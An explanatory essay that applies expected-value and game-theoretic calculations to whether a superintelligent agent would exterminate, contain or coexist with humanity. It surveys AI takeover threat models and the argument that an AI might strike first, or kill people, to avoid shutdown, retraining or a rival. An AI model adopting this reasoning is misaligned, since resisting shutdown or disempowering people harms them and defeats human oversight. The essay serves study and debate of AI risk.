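# Would a Superintelligent Agent Choose to Exterminate a Species? Expected Value Under Deep Uncertainty

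## The question and the calculation behind it

A superintelligent agent is a system that outperforms humans at almost every cognitive task and acts to achieve goals. Whether such an agent would choose to wipe out a species, usually humans, is a long-standing question in the philosophy of AI risk, and it became a public dispute in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on 8 September with a warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, as International Business Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Others replied that no such outcome is realistic. Will Douglas Heaven, an editor answering readers' questions in MIT Technology Review's *Could AI really kill us all?* (2026), said no outright. The Los Angeles Times commentary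 *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argued that we should watch the people who run the systems rather than the systems themselves.

Coxon and Hubinger were both talking about future systems. Hubinger added that current models are not an extinction threat, and Coxon told CNN the same.

Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% still does not know whether or why an agent would choose extinction. Researchers use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", while Elon Musk has put its probability at around 20% and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Geoffrey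 Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, goes further and calls these forecasts "prophecies". In remarks quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he added that every one of them rests on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. Coxon partly concedes this, writing that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", as quoted in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. The assumptions can still be written down. Any scenario in which an agent kills people on purpose rests partly on the assumption that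 the agent would find the killing worth the trouble, and simple arithmetic is enough to show the structure of that assumption.

### Control, by-product and project

Much of the debate runs together three outcomes that need separate arguments. An agent *takes control* when people can no longer correct it or switch it off. *By-product extinction* happens when an agent's other activities kill a species without aiming at its death. An *extermination project* is a deliberate attempt to kill every member of a species. (People could also use AI to kill other people, but then a human makes the choice, and the question of what the agent would choose does not arise.)

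Many of the best-known arguments concern control. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad sets out one of them, due to Joe Carlsmith. It has six premises: by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; people will have strong incentives to do so; it will be much harder to build agents whose goals suit us than agents that merely look attractive to deploy; some of the badly aligned ones will seek power over humans; this will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity; and such disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. All six could be true without anyone dying. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in the week of the quarrel, also separates loss of control from death. In a post that Axios quotes, he expects that without more robust alignment people will permanently lose control of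 a superintelligence, and adds that if so, "most people could die". He presents these deaths as a possibility, and even the death of most people would not be extinction.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI could cause human extinction as a by-product. On the podcast Clearer Thinking he said that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". He means this literally, "like the last human drawing the last breath", as he told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The thought experiment about a machine that turns all matter on Earth into paper clips also describes extinction as a by-product. The blogger Sean Goedecke compares it to the destruction of an anthill under a new road, and contrasts it with an AI deliberately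 killing everyone to stop them from getting in its way.

According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, people who fear AI are not usually worried about robots that actively try to exterminate us. The explainer describes a well-known exception, the AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027", in which superintelligent systems push people to the margins and by the mid-2030s decide that humans are an inconvenience and exterminate them. The usual reason given for deliberate extermination is that people would be an obstacle, since they might switch the agent off or build a rival to it.

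But killing is only one way to deal with an obstacle. The agent could also choose *containment*, taking control and leaving the other species alive but unable to interfere. Keeping people as pets, as some have speculated AI systems might do, would be a form of containment. Or the agent could choose *coexistence*, continuing to share the world without taking control or killing. An argument that people are in the way therefore supports doing something about them, but killing them all would need a further argument.

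Killing everyone as a by-product of other activities can look the same from outside as setting out to exterminate them, since a very capable agent would presumably foresee the deaths. The difference would show in how the agent treated survivors. If a few thousand people lived through its construction work, an agent that had set out to exterminate humanity would go after them, while an indifferent agent would do so only if they later got in its way.

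### Goals, means and unknown odds

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants only because it helps achieve another goal. A mathematician may want a proof for its own sake and a grant because it pays for the time to work on the proof. Hardly anyone in this debate supposes that an agent would have human extinction as a final goal. Business Today's summary of the dispute notes that the worry is not necessarily that an AI would "hate" humans. The question is therefore whether an agent would judge extermination a better means to its final goals than every alternative.

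*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that many different final goals make the same means useful. Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave a leading definition in 2012. Bostrom calls some instrumental values convergent because attaining them would raise an agent's chance of realising its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The usual examples are resources and survival. An agent that wants to prove theorems and an agent that wants to make paper clips would each achieve more with extra computers, and less if somebody switched the agent off.

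Thorstad objects that this definition combines the claim that power would help with most goals and the claim that most agents would pursue it. The first may be true and the second false, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Carlsmith's conclusion requires the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Even that claim does not imply extermination because, as noted above, an agent can disempower people without killing them. Instrumental convergence explains at most why an agent might want people out of its way.

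*Deep uncertainty* is a state in which the agent cannot justify one set of probabilities, or cannot list all the outcomes. In ordinary risk, it can do both. A life insurer does not know which of its customers will die this year, but it can use mortality tables to estimate how many will. The deaths recorded in those tables are a *reference class*, a set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. An agent that has never driven a species extinct has no cases of its own. It could look at the species that humans have driven extinct, but few of those extinctions were deliberate and none of the victims could organise a defence, so it is unclear how much the agent could learn from them about a species that builds laboratories and armies. Superintelligence does not automatically remove the difficulty, because even a better reasoner is limited by the evidence available, and there may be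 little of it here.

### The calculation

It is easiest to begin as if the agent did know the odds. Suppose it scores each outcome by how far that outcome meets its goals. The *expected value* of a course of action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an extermination project that either succeeds or fails, this comes to

EV = p·Vs + (1 − p)·Vf − C

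where p is the chance of success, Vs is the value of the world after success, Vf is the value of the world after failure, and C is the cost of the attempt. The cost includes side effects, such as damage to power plants or factories that the agent itself relies on, and the agent pays it whether or not the project works.

A positive expected value is not enough to make the project worth doing. It has to exceed Valt, the value of the best thing the agent could do instead. Setting the two equal and solving for p yields the *break-even probability*, the chance of success at which the project is exactly as good as the best alternative:

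break-even p = (Valt + C − Vf) / (Vs − Vf)

The numerator is what the agent risks by trying, which is the value of its alternative minus the value of failure, plus the cost of the attempt. The denominator is the difference in value between success and failure.

Suppose outcomes are valued on a scale from 0, the agent's destruction, to 100, where it gets all it wants. Success in killing everyone is worth 100, and coexistence is worth 60. Failure is worth 0, because survivors can be expected to destroy the agent if they can. If making the attempt subtracts nothing from these values, the break-even probability of success is 60/100, or 60%. If it subtracts 5 points whether it succeeds or fails, the break-even probability rises to 65/100, or 65%. In either case, an agent that rates its chance of killing everyone at 50% should leave people alone, even though it has no concern for them and would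 prefer a world without them.

All these numbers are invented, and it is worth seeing how far the answer moves when they change:

- If a failed attempt would only set the agent back, to 30 say, then at no cost the break-even probability falls from 60% to about 43%.
- If the agent expects people to shut it down soon, so that leaving them alone is worth only 5, then it should try at anything above a 5% chance. Desperate agents rationally take long odds.
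- If coexistence is worth 97 and the attempt costs 5, the formula returns 102%. No chance of success is high enough, because even a certain success would leave the agent with 95.

Now suppose the agent has a third option, containment, which would leave people alive but powerless. The agent values that outcome at 99, one point less than a world without people, because they take up some room and need some watching. It has a 70% chance of achieving containment, and failure is again worth 0, so the expected value is 0.7 × 99, or 69.3. Extermination at a 50% chance is still worth 50 and coexistence 60, so the agent should choose containment. For extermination to win, its chance of success would now have to exceed 69.3%, up from 60% before. This threshold rose because the agent has a better alternative, even though successful extermination is worth the same as before. An argument about how much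 an agent would gain from our absence can therefore be correct at every step and still not show that the agent would kill us.

The example depends on the assumption that containing a species is easier than killing all of it. If both had a 70% chance of success, extermination would have the higher expected value, 70 to 69.3. The result also depends on valuing containment at 99. A contained species might break out, and somebody has to guard it for as long as it exists. If those burdens lowered the value of containment to 80, its expected value would be 56, and coexistence would be the best of the three options.

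However, the figures leave out one advantage of containment. An agent that has contained a species can still exterminate it later, but it may not be able to reverse an extinction. The benefit of delaying an irreversible act until the agent knows more is called the *option value of waiting*, and it should matter most to an agent that is unsure of its estimates.

Waiting does not settle the matter permanently, though. Once the agent is securely in control, a failed attempt would not necessarily be fatal to it, and it mostly has to choose between a world without humans, worth 100, and a world with them, worth 99. A mild preference for living humans, worth two points, would lower the empty world to 98 and reverse the order. Without any such preference, the agent has no reason to give up even the one point. The same comparison applies to by-product extinction. An agent that kills people as a side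 effect of pursuing other goals never calculates the odds that an extermination attempt would succeed. It only declines to make the sacrifice needed to spare them, and Soares argues that an indifferent agent would decline even when that sacrifice is small.

The p in the formula is the agent's own estimate of its chance of success if it tries. The p(doom) in the September dispute is a different quantity. Hubinger's figure is an observer's estimate that extinction happens at all, which also depends on whether anyone builds such an agent and whether it would try. Different scenarios fit the same 10%. There might be a 20% chance that an agent arises and attempts extermination, and a 50% chance that the attempt works. Or there might be a 10% chance that an indifferent agent takes over and paves the planet, causing extinction without ever aiming at it. Making coexistence more attractive to the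 agent could prevent the attempt in the first scenario, but would do nothing about an agent that had already taken over in the second.

All of this assumes that the agent has goals and compares its options by expected value. Thorstad notes that this may not be obvious of artificial agents. The calculation is best read as a way to locate disagreements, since anyone who predicts whether an agent would exterminate a species is committed to some view about the quantities in the calculation.

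### Where people disagree

Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky hold that almost any agent that does not care about us would gain by killing everyone, whether on purpose or as a side effect. They write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, that people will die "with very high probability" unless the international community intervenes. An opposing view is that extermination is a poor choice, because a capable agent could get nearly as much of what it wants by safer means. Some hold that sparing humanity would take so little of a dominant agent's resources that even a slight preference, for people or against them, would decide the matter. Sceptics such as Thorstad doubt that anyone can assign values to the outcomes for an agent whose goals are unknown, and so doubt that a prediction follows in either direction. The disagreement is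 partly about facts, such as how hard it is to kill every member of a species and whether the behaviour of present AI systems helps predict the goals of later ones. It is also about what a rational agent should do when it cannot estimate p.

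## The case that killing everyone pays by default

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent agent to be so much stronger than its opponents that it could hardly fail, so the difficulty of estimating p doesn't worry them much. They think even a small gain would then be reason enough for it to wipe people out.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes the case at length. According to its online *Resources for Chapter 5*, the book covers what motive an AI would have for killing us and why it would not leave us alone in so big a universe. Lawfare places the book in a long line of works on catastrophic AI risk that includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and the book starts from instrumental convergence as Bostrom defined it. Two shorter texts set out the reasoning step by step: Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) and *The Problem*, an essay written mainly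 by Rob Bensinger for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Between them, they argue that an AI could use the energy in our bodies, that heavy industry would kill us anyway, and that we might build the AI a rival. Soares calls the conclusion overdetermined, meaning he thinks it would hold even if one of these arguments failed.

### Matter and energy

Soares begins with Yudkowsky's line that people are "made of atoms which [the AI] can use for something else". Living things also store energy, and an agent that burned the biosphere could carry out its other plans a little sooner. The obvious reply is that the Earth holds very little energy compared with the sun, so a sensible agent would mine asteroids instead.

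Soares thinks this reply compares the wrong things, because the agent can take both the biosphere and the sun. An indifferent agent would consider only whether the biosphere yields more energy than harvesting it uses. Similarly, an oil company with one enormous field will still drill a small one if it covers its costs.

In the break-even formula, the sun's energy counts towards the value of both success (Vs) and the best alternative (Valt), so it cancels out of the gain from killing, Vs − Valt. Soares does not need this gain to be large, but it must exceed the value of the resources that collection uses.

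Burning the biosphere would yield very little energy. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that burning a square metre of it releases about ten times the energy a square metre receives from sunlight in a day. On that figure, the whole harvest would be a one-time gain equal to about ten days of sunlight. He thinks it would be valuable because it gives the agent a head start. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach, and an agent that sets off earlier can reach more of them.

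An agent would also gain little by taking the Earth's share of sunlight. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, puts that share at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's output, less than one part in two billion. He compares giving it up to Bernard Arnault handing over $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but will not do for a goal he does not share. Paul Christiano, replying under Soares's post, also guesses that killing people would add only between a billionth and a trillionth to an agent's resources.

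Yudkowsky is right that a small price is still a price. However, a small gain can justify only a small risk, as a rearrangement of the formula shows. Extermination beats the alternative when

Vs − Valt > C + (1 − p)(Vs − Vf)

so the gain has to exceed the cost of the attempt plus the chance of failure multiplied by what failure would lose. Take the scale from 0 to 100 again and suppose that value rises in proportion to energy. The gain from the Earth's sunlight is then 0.000000045 points. If failure would destroy the agent and the attempt costs nothing, the chance of failure has to be below one in two billion. Few plans of any kind are that safe.

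Suppose instead that survivors cannot hurt the agent, so a failed attempt leaves it where it would have been without trying. Then Vf equals Valt, and if the attempt takes no resources, any chance of success above zero makes it worthwhile for the agent. The energy argument therefore works for an agent that no one can harm, which is the kind Soares and Yudkowsky have in mind, but fails badly for one that survivors could harm.

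### Extinction without a decision to kill

An agent could also make the Earth uninhabitable without wanting anything that people have. MIRI describes an agent that thinks at superhuman speed and builds machines that build more machines. Waste and heat from its engineering projects could make the planet unliveable "within a few months". In Soares's version, the agent encloses the sun to capture all its light, and the Earth freezes. Christiano finds a climate wrecked by rapid industry much more plausible than an enclosed sun, and more important. The book's online supplement, If Anyone Builds It, gives a broad version of this as the most likely outcome, in which the AI uses up the Earth for some purpose of its own and wipes out humanity in the process.

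Extinction of this kind is a side effect of building, so the agent has no p to estimate. It compares building at full speed with building in a way that keeps the Earth habitable. Let s be what the agent loses by keeping the Earth habitable, and b what it gains from living people. It spares them if b is greater than s. For a completely indifferent agent b is zero, so it does not spare them if s is even slightly above zero. Humans have driven other species extinct in much the same way, by clearing land for farms.

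Doubts about success therefore have less force here. If it would be nearly impossible to hunt down every last human, the agent has a good reason not to try, but no reason to build fewer factories. The difficulty still affects the outcome, because whether people in shelters survive depends on how far the construction goes. Frozen or boiling oceans would leave very few refuges, while a ruined climate might kill billions of people and still leave some alive.

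Ryan Greenblatt finds it implausible that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, but he accepts this argument for the indifferent agent. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he writes that if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. He doubts that AIs would lack such a motive, so he puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25%. Of that, 15 percentage points come from industrial expansion, about 4 from AIs that actively want people dead, and about 5 from killing that helps an AI seize or keep power. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the exact figures deserve little trust, but even this critic attributes most of the risk to something other than a plan to exterminate people.

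People would presumably resist an agent that was heating their planet. If they could stop the construction, the agent would again face a risk of failure and would have to deal with them before it built anything. So the by-product argument applies to an agent that has already taken control, or to one that builds too fast for anyone to respond.

Christiano adds a reason for haste that is missing from Soares's post. A single unchallenged agent loses almost nothing by waiting a few days, but if several AI systems are fighting each other, the one that moves a few days sooner may end up with a much larger share of everything, so an agent could lose far more by showing restraint. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares replied that he does not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive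 advantage. If he is right, what may be the best explanation for an agent's hurry no longer applies.

### Removing a possible rival

Soares's remaining argument is that people would be dangerous to the agent because they have just built one superintelligence and could build another. Even if people were no match for the first agent, a second superintelligence with different goals could be. Soares thinks taking people apart would be easier than protecting everything the agent owns from whatever they build next. MIRI likewise expects that an agent with an easy way to eliminate all its rivals permanently would probably use it.

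The threat of a rival lowers Valt in the formula. Coexistence was worth 60 in the earlier example. If there is a one-in-three chance that people build a rival that takes everything from the agent, that value falls to 40. The break-even probability then falls from 60% to 40%, assuming the attempt itself uses up nothing the agent values. The argument would apply even to an agent with modest wants, since a rival could take away the little it has.

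But the agent could also contain people instead of killing them. People need chip factories, power stations and a great many computers to build a rival superintelligence, and the agent could take these away. The danger of a rival would justify killing everyone only if the agent judged that doing so would take fewer resources or be safer than keeping people unable to build one.

Soares argues in a footnote that killing people would be much easier than containing them. Containment would require pervasive monitoring that detects every attempt to build a competitor and keeps working while people do their best to subvert it. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks. His argument is stronger over long periods, because containment has to succeed every year, while extinction would end the risk of a breakout. If the chance of a serious breakout is one in a million each year, the chance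 of at least one over a million years is about 63%, and an agent that plans to reach other galaxies has to consider periods that long.

A commenter under the post replied that policing humans would take far less than a trillionth of the agent's resources. Even several superintelligent guards for every living person would not use much energy compared with what people's own bodies use. The guards would not need any special technology, because they would be more copies of the secure machines that an AI society would have everywhere else. Christiano similarly estimates that a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance that humans seriously inconvenience it well below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

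These are guesses, but their direction seems right. The agent would keep learning and building while its captives could not, so the yearly chance of a breakout should fall. If that chance starts at one in a million and shrinks by 1% a year, the total chance of a breakout never exceeds one in ten thousand, however long the agent waits.

With Christiano's figures, containment is worth about 99.9999999 on a scale where a world without people is worth 100. An agent certain of achieving either would still choose to kill, for a gain of a ten-millionth of a point. It would choose containment if failure would be fatal to it and killing everyone had a chance of failure more than about one in a billion higher than containing them. Soares can reply that his agent would be certain of both. But then the agent would have almost nothing to fear from us, and the argument was that it would kill us out of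 fear.

Pre-emption makes more sense for a weaker agent. Christiano thinks a weak AI might find that killing most people is the easiest way to win a conflict, and Redwood Research's notes also predict more deaths from less powerful AIs, which would find it harder to take over without killing people. However, a weaker agent is less likely to succeed in killing everyone, and it would lose more if it failed. It also has little need to kill everyone, because once most people were dead and it controlled the factories, the survivors would be unable to build a superintelligence, at least for a long while.

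### Three assumptions behind the case

Soares assumes that the AI is completely indifferent to people. After commenters objected that an AI might care about people a little, he added a sentence to the top of the post saying that it explains why an AI "truly indifferent to humanity" would destroy all life that originated on Earth. He acknowledged in the discussion that this does not establish that AI will probably kill us. That conclusion also requires the claim that AI is unlikely to care about us at all, which he does not defend in any depth in the post. He says only that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment.

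He conceded more than that in his reply to Christiano. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects such an AI to build an improved facsimile of humanity, which he counts as killing us. He also said he was not arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity on a spare asteroid. If Anyone Builds It sounds more certain, but Yudkowsky and Soares explain in the book that its title is not a claim of complete certainty. They mean it the way someone might shout "you'll die" at a friend about to drink poison. MIRI's research leadership still puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon, and that figure depends on the claim about caring as well as on the arguments for the indifferent agent.

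The case also assumes that more resources always help the agent achieve its goals. If the agent already has enough, a world without people is worth no more to it than a world with them. In that case, Vs equals Valt, and the formula gives a break-even probability of at least 100%.

Yudkowsky offers several reasons to expect goals without such a limit. The simplest is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Developers want systems that solve very hard problems, and he thinks training for this also produces agents that do not stop early. Even a lazy agent might not stay harmless, because building a tireless servant could be the easiest way for it to get things done. He also expects training to produce a jumble of perhaps a hundred wants. At least one of them would probably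 be a want that more energy could always satisfy a little better, and he thinks one is enough to make an agent enclose the sun.

The commercial argument is fairly convincing that agents will work hard, but less convincing that they will have goals without limit. A customer who pays for a cure for cancer wants an agent that works tirelessly until it has the cure, and has no use for one that then goes on to enclose the sun. The argument from a jumble of wants can also support the opposite conclusion. If training leaves an agent with a hundred wants that nobody chose, one of them may concern the people it learned from. Christiano makes this argument from the messiness of preferences, and says he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology on which one could be confident that an AI would not care about people at all.

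The energy argument in particular also depends on overwhelming capability, because it holds only if the AI runs almost no risk of failure. MIRI suggests picturing at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments take time, so thinking faster would not speed up all their work equally. But it expects fast thinkers to get by with fewer tests, as the designers of space probes do, and so to beat humanity as surely as a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

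That comparison supports the claim that the agent would win, but not that it would kill everyone. A modern army could defeat a medieval kingdom without being able, or wanting, to find every peasant in it. The essay makes a similar jump when it says that an agent could pursue many takeover plans at once and that only one needs to work for humanity to go extinct. Ten independent plans with a 20% chance each would give an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. But the plans would probably not be independent, because the first to fail would put people on their guard. And if a takeover did succeed, the agent would control humanity but would still have to kill everyone to cause extinction.

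Lawfare considers the book's central thesis unproven partly because, in its view, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity. A commenter on Soares's post raised the related possibility that the first AI to try to eradicate humanity may not be strong enough to do it. The case that killing everyone pays is weakest for such an agent, which would have a real chance of failing and a great deal to lose. People who survived its attempt would also be much harder to surprise again.

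## The case that extermination is a poor bet

An agent that might fail to exterminate humanity has to consider what it would lose by trying. On one view it would lose a lot, because people keep its machines running and would go on trading with it, and because it could get most of what it wants without a fight. If so, a world without people is worth less to the agent than it appears, the alternatives are worth more, and a clear-headed agent would not attempt extermination.

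### An agent that needs its victims

AI systems run on chips that people make and electricity that people generate. The AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argue in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that we are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to us. They expect a superintelligence to recognise this and try to preserve humanity, which would make mutual benefit far more likely than competition.

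The break-even formula supports them for as long as the agent depends on people. Suppose that killing everyone would leave the agent with machines that wear out and nobody to repair them, so that success is worth 30 points instead of 100, while coexistence is still worth 60. Success would then leave the agent 30 points worse off than coexistence, so the attempt would not be worthwhile however likely it was to succeed.

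Richards and colleagues also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. One species can drive another extinct by competing for its resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its environment, and none of this takes much intelligence. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and may have helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. They think current AI can do none of these things to us, because we supply its resources, it cannot hunt, and we control its effect on the climate. But the plant example is awkward for their argument, because the plants killed other species as a by-product of growing, which is what Soares fears an AI would do.

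The argument also depends on AI still needing human labour, as Richards and colleagues acknowledge. If machines did all the mining, shipping, chip-making, power generation and construction, they write, a superintelligent AI could perhaps decide that humans were superfluous and kill us. In 2023 they did not expect such an economy in the foreseeable future, because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software. They also thought that people could intervene at each major step towards it.

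Automation would have to be almost complete before the agent could do without people. Suppose its supply chain has 20 essential links, and it is 95% sure that machines could run any given link unaided. If the links fail independently, it should be only about 36% sure that the whole chain would work without people. An agent that has never run an economy alone also has good reason to doubt the 95%. It could find out whether the chain works by letting machines take over one link at a time while people are still around to fix whatever breaks.

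The agent's dependence on people gives it a reason to wait, but only until their replacement is ready. People would probably help to build that replacement, since a company that automates a mine saves on wages. The checkpoints work only if somebody recognises one and is willing to give up the savings. Richards and colleagues consider the possibility that a superintelligence would manipulate people into building power plants for it, and they recommend remedies like those used against phishing, such as training and software tools. These may work against today's scams, but they seem weak against a system that outperforms people at almost every cognitive task.

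The agent would need only the people who run the mines, factories and power stations, and those who feed and train them. This dependence makes extinction a bad choice for the agent, but it does not rule out a takeover or even a very large number of deaths.

The economist Joshua Gans argues instead from our dependence on AI. He says a superintelligence would have little reason to kill us as a threat, because we would hardly threaten something so useful. He takes our reluctance to slow AI development as evidence of how much we value it. On his account, an AI would have to worry about us only once it was no longer worth maintaining.

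This conflates AI in general with a particular AI. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40%. A replacement whose goals overlap by 80% would be worth much more to the owner, who therefore has a strong reason to switch the first system off or retrain it, just as software companies retire old versions of their products. A society can value AI highly and still replace a particular agent. An agent with its own goals would count being replaced as a defeat, however well its successors did.

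### Cheaper ways to the same ends

Even an agent that no longer needed people might find it easier to live alongside them than to exterminate them. Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that powerful parties with different goals usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. Gelada monkeys, for example, let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, which are easier prey. Humans could wipe out bees but benefit from their pollination. We could probably come close to wiping out jellyfish too, but swimmers find it easier to move away from them. We hardly think about plankton.

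He accepts that a superintelligent AI could eliminate people if it saw them as a threat. His main point is that its choice would depend on whether eliminating people was easier than avoiding them, and greater capability makes both easier. Divers with a device that could kill whole schools of jellyfish might still use it only on the ones in their way.

Brennan-Marquez adds that destruction tends to become more dangerous for the destroyer as it goes on, because the victims retaliate, and desperate people can do damage out of proportion to their numbers. An extermination project would then be most dangerous near its end, when the agent was hunting the last survivors. Killing them would also gain it the least, since a few scattered survivors use few resources and build no rivals. An agent that weighed the danger against the gain at each stage might well stop short of extinction.

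His evidence is weaker than his logic. He observes that we avoid or ignore vastly more sea creatures than there are mammals we have ever meaningfully dealt with. But most of those sea creatures live in places we have little use for. Species whose habitat we wanted are more relevant, and he concedes that our indifference has left many rainforest plants and animals considerably worse off. He also concedes that an indifferent AI with an unlucky goal, such as turning the Earth into a perfect sphere, could doom civilisation. People live among the mines, farms and power stations that an expanding agent would want, so our position is more like that of the rainforest species than that of the sea creatures.

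Getting rich is another easy alternative to extermination. An agent much better than people at nearly all work could sell its labour and grow far wealthier than any human without needing to fight. If people were too weak to resist it, they would also be too weak to get in its way. If there were many AIs, those with property would have their own reason to uphold the law, since a system that let some AIs take people's savings might later let them take the property of any AI that had fallen behind.

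These reasons hold only while the agent expects the law to remain useful to it. AIs that could coordinate well might agree to respect one another's property while seizing people's, as human societies have often done to outsiders. An agent might also obey the law only until it could break it safely. Acting lawfully is also slow. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, notes in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* that turning the planet into paper-clip factories would require planning permission. He finds this reassuring, but an agent in a hurry might see it as a reason to remove the people who grant permission.

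The law does not currently give AIs a way to get rich honestly and keep the money. Salib and Goldstein explain that an AI cannot own property or make an enforceable contract, and its owner may confiscate anything it earns.

### Trading with someone you could replace

AI researcher Katja Grace argues in her essay *We Don't Trade With Ants* that we don't trade with ants mainly because we cannot talk to them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes for us, for instance, if we could tell them what we wanted and what we would give them in return. People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often cite ants, but people and AI systems already talk to each other, so the same obstacle would not prevent trade between them.

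Soares replied in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a capable enough AI would take us apart once it could turn our atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that needs no payment. He thinks we keep cows partly because we cannot yet turn their parts into anything more useful, and that cultured meat may change this. The horse population collapsed when cars arrived, and the remaining horses are here because some people like having them.

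Trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. An AI that spends an hour on repairs loses an hour of research, so it gains by paying a person to do the repairs if the person charges less than the research is worth. Salib and Goldstein use this principle, called comparative advantage, to argue that people could still have something to sell long after AIs have overtaken them at every valuable task.

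Comparative advantage shows that trading with a person can be better than ignoring them, but not that the agent would want to keep them. Suppose a person's work is worth 2 units a day to the agent after wages, while the land and energy that support that person would yield 5 if a machine used them instead. Soares is therefore right that a good trading partner can still be worth replacing.

However, the agent has to weigh the extra 3 units against the resources and danger involved in taking the land. As in the energy argument, an agent that no one can harm gains from replacement, but a weaker agent would probably do better to keep trading.

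### Why both sides might strike first

War could break out even if peace would be very profitable. Salib and Goldstein show how this could happen using a two-player game in which people and AIs can each attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. Attacks by people include shutting the AI down, retraining it or bringing it under total control. The payoffs are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

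| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking whatever people do, and people face the same payoffs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

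In setting the game's payoffs, Salib and Goldstein assume that a winner gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of those resources, and that attacking is better than defending. They also treat every attack as all-or-nothing, because a half-beaten opponent would regroup. For example, an AI that killed one chief executive to avoid being shut down would soon face a much broader coalition. Each side therefore has a reason to aim for the other's permanent defeat. But containment would also be a permanent defeat, so the game does not explain why an agent would kill everyone.

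Companies have another reason to attack. A company that shuts down a misaligned system gets the benefits of a better-behaved replacement, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else.

Much depends on the 5,000 assigned to a surprise attack. If peace would give the agent nearly everything it could win by fighting, the damage from an attack might make attacking worth less than peace. If a surprise attack were worth 2,500, an AI that trusts people to leave it alone would do best to leave them alone too. Fear could still start a war. The AI gets nothing if it holds back and people attack, so it would do better to strike first if it puts the chance of a human attack above one in three. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the conflict could take this form, which game theorists call an assurance game. They study the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of conflict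 to resolve.

### What property and contracts might change

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, as companies can. They think simpler measures would fail. For example, threatening to punish an AI adds no deterrent if it already expects people to shut it down.

A right not to be deleted does better, at least with the payoffs in the table. If it moves 1,500 points from people to an AI that submits, the AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. If people grew kind enough to leave the AI alone, they would be less safe, because it could then gain 5,000 by attacking.

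This peace is fragile. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right would work. People would have to give up more than 1,000 points to keep the AI obedient, and would end up with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. And because people lose something by granting the right, the AI would have reason to doubt that they would honour it for long.

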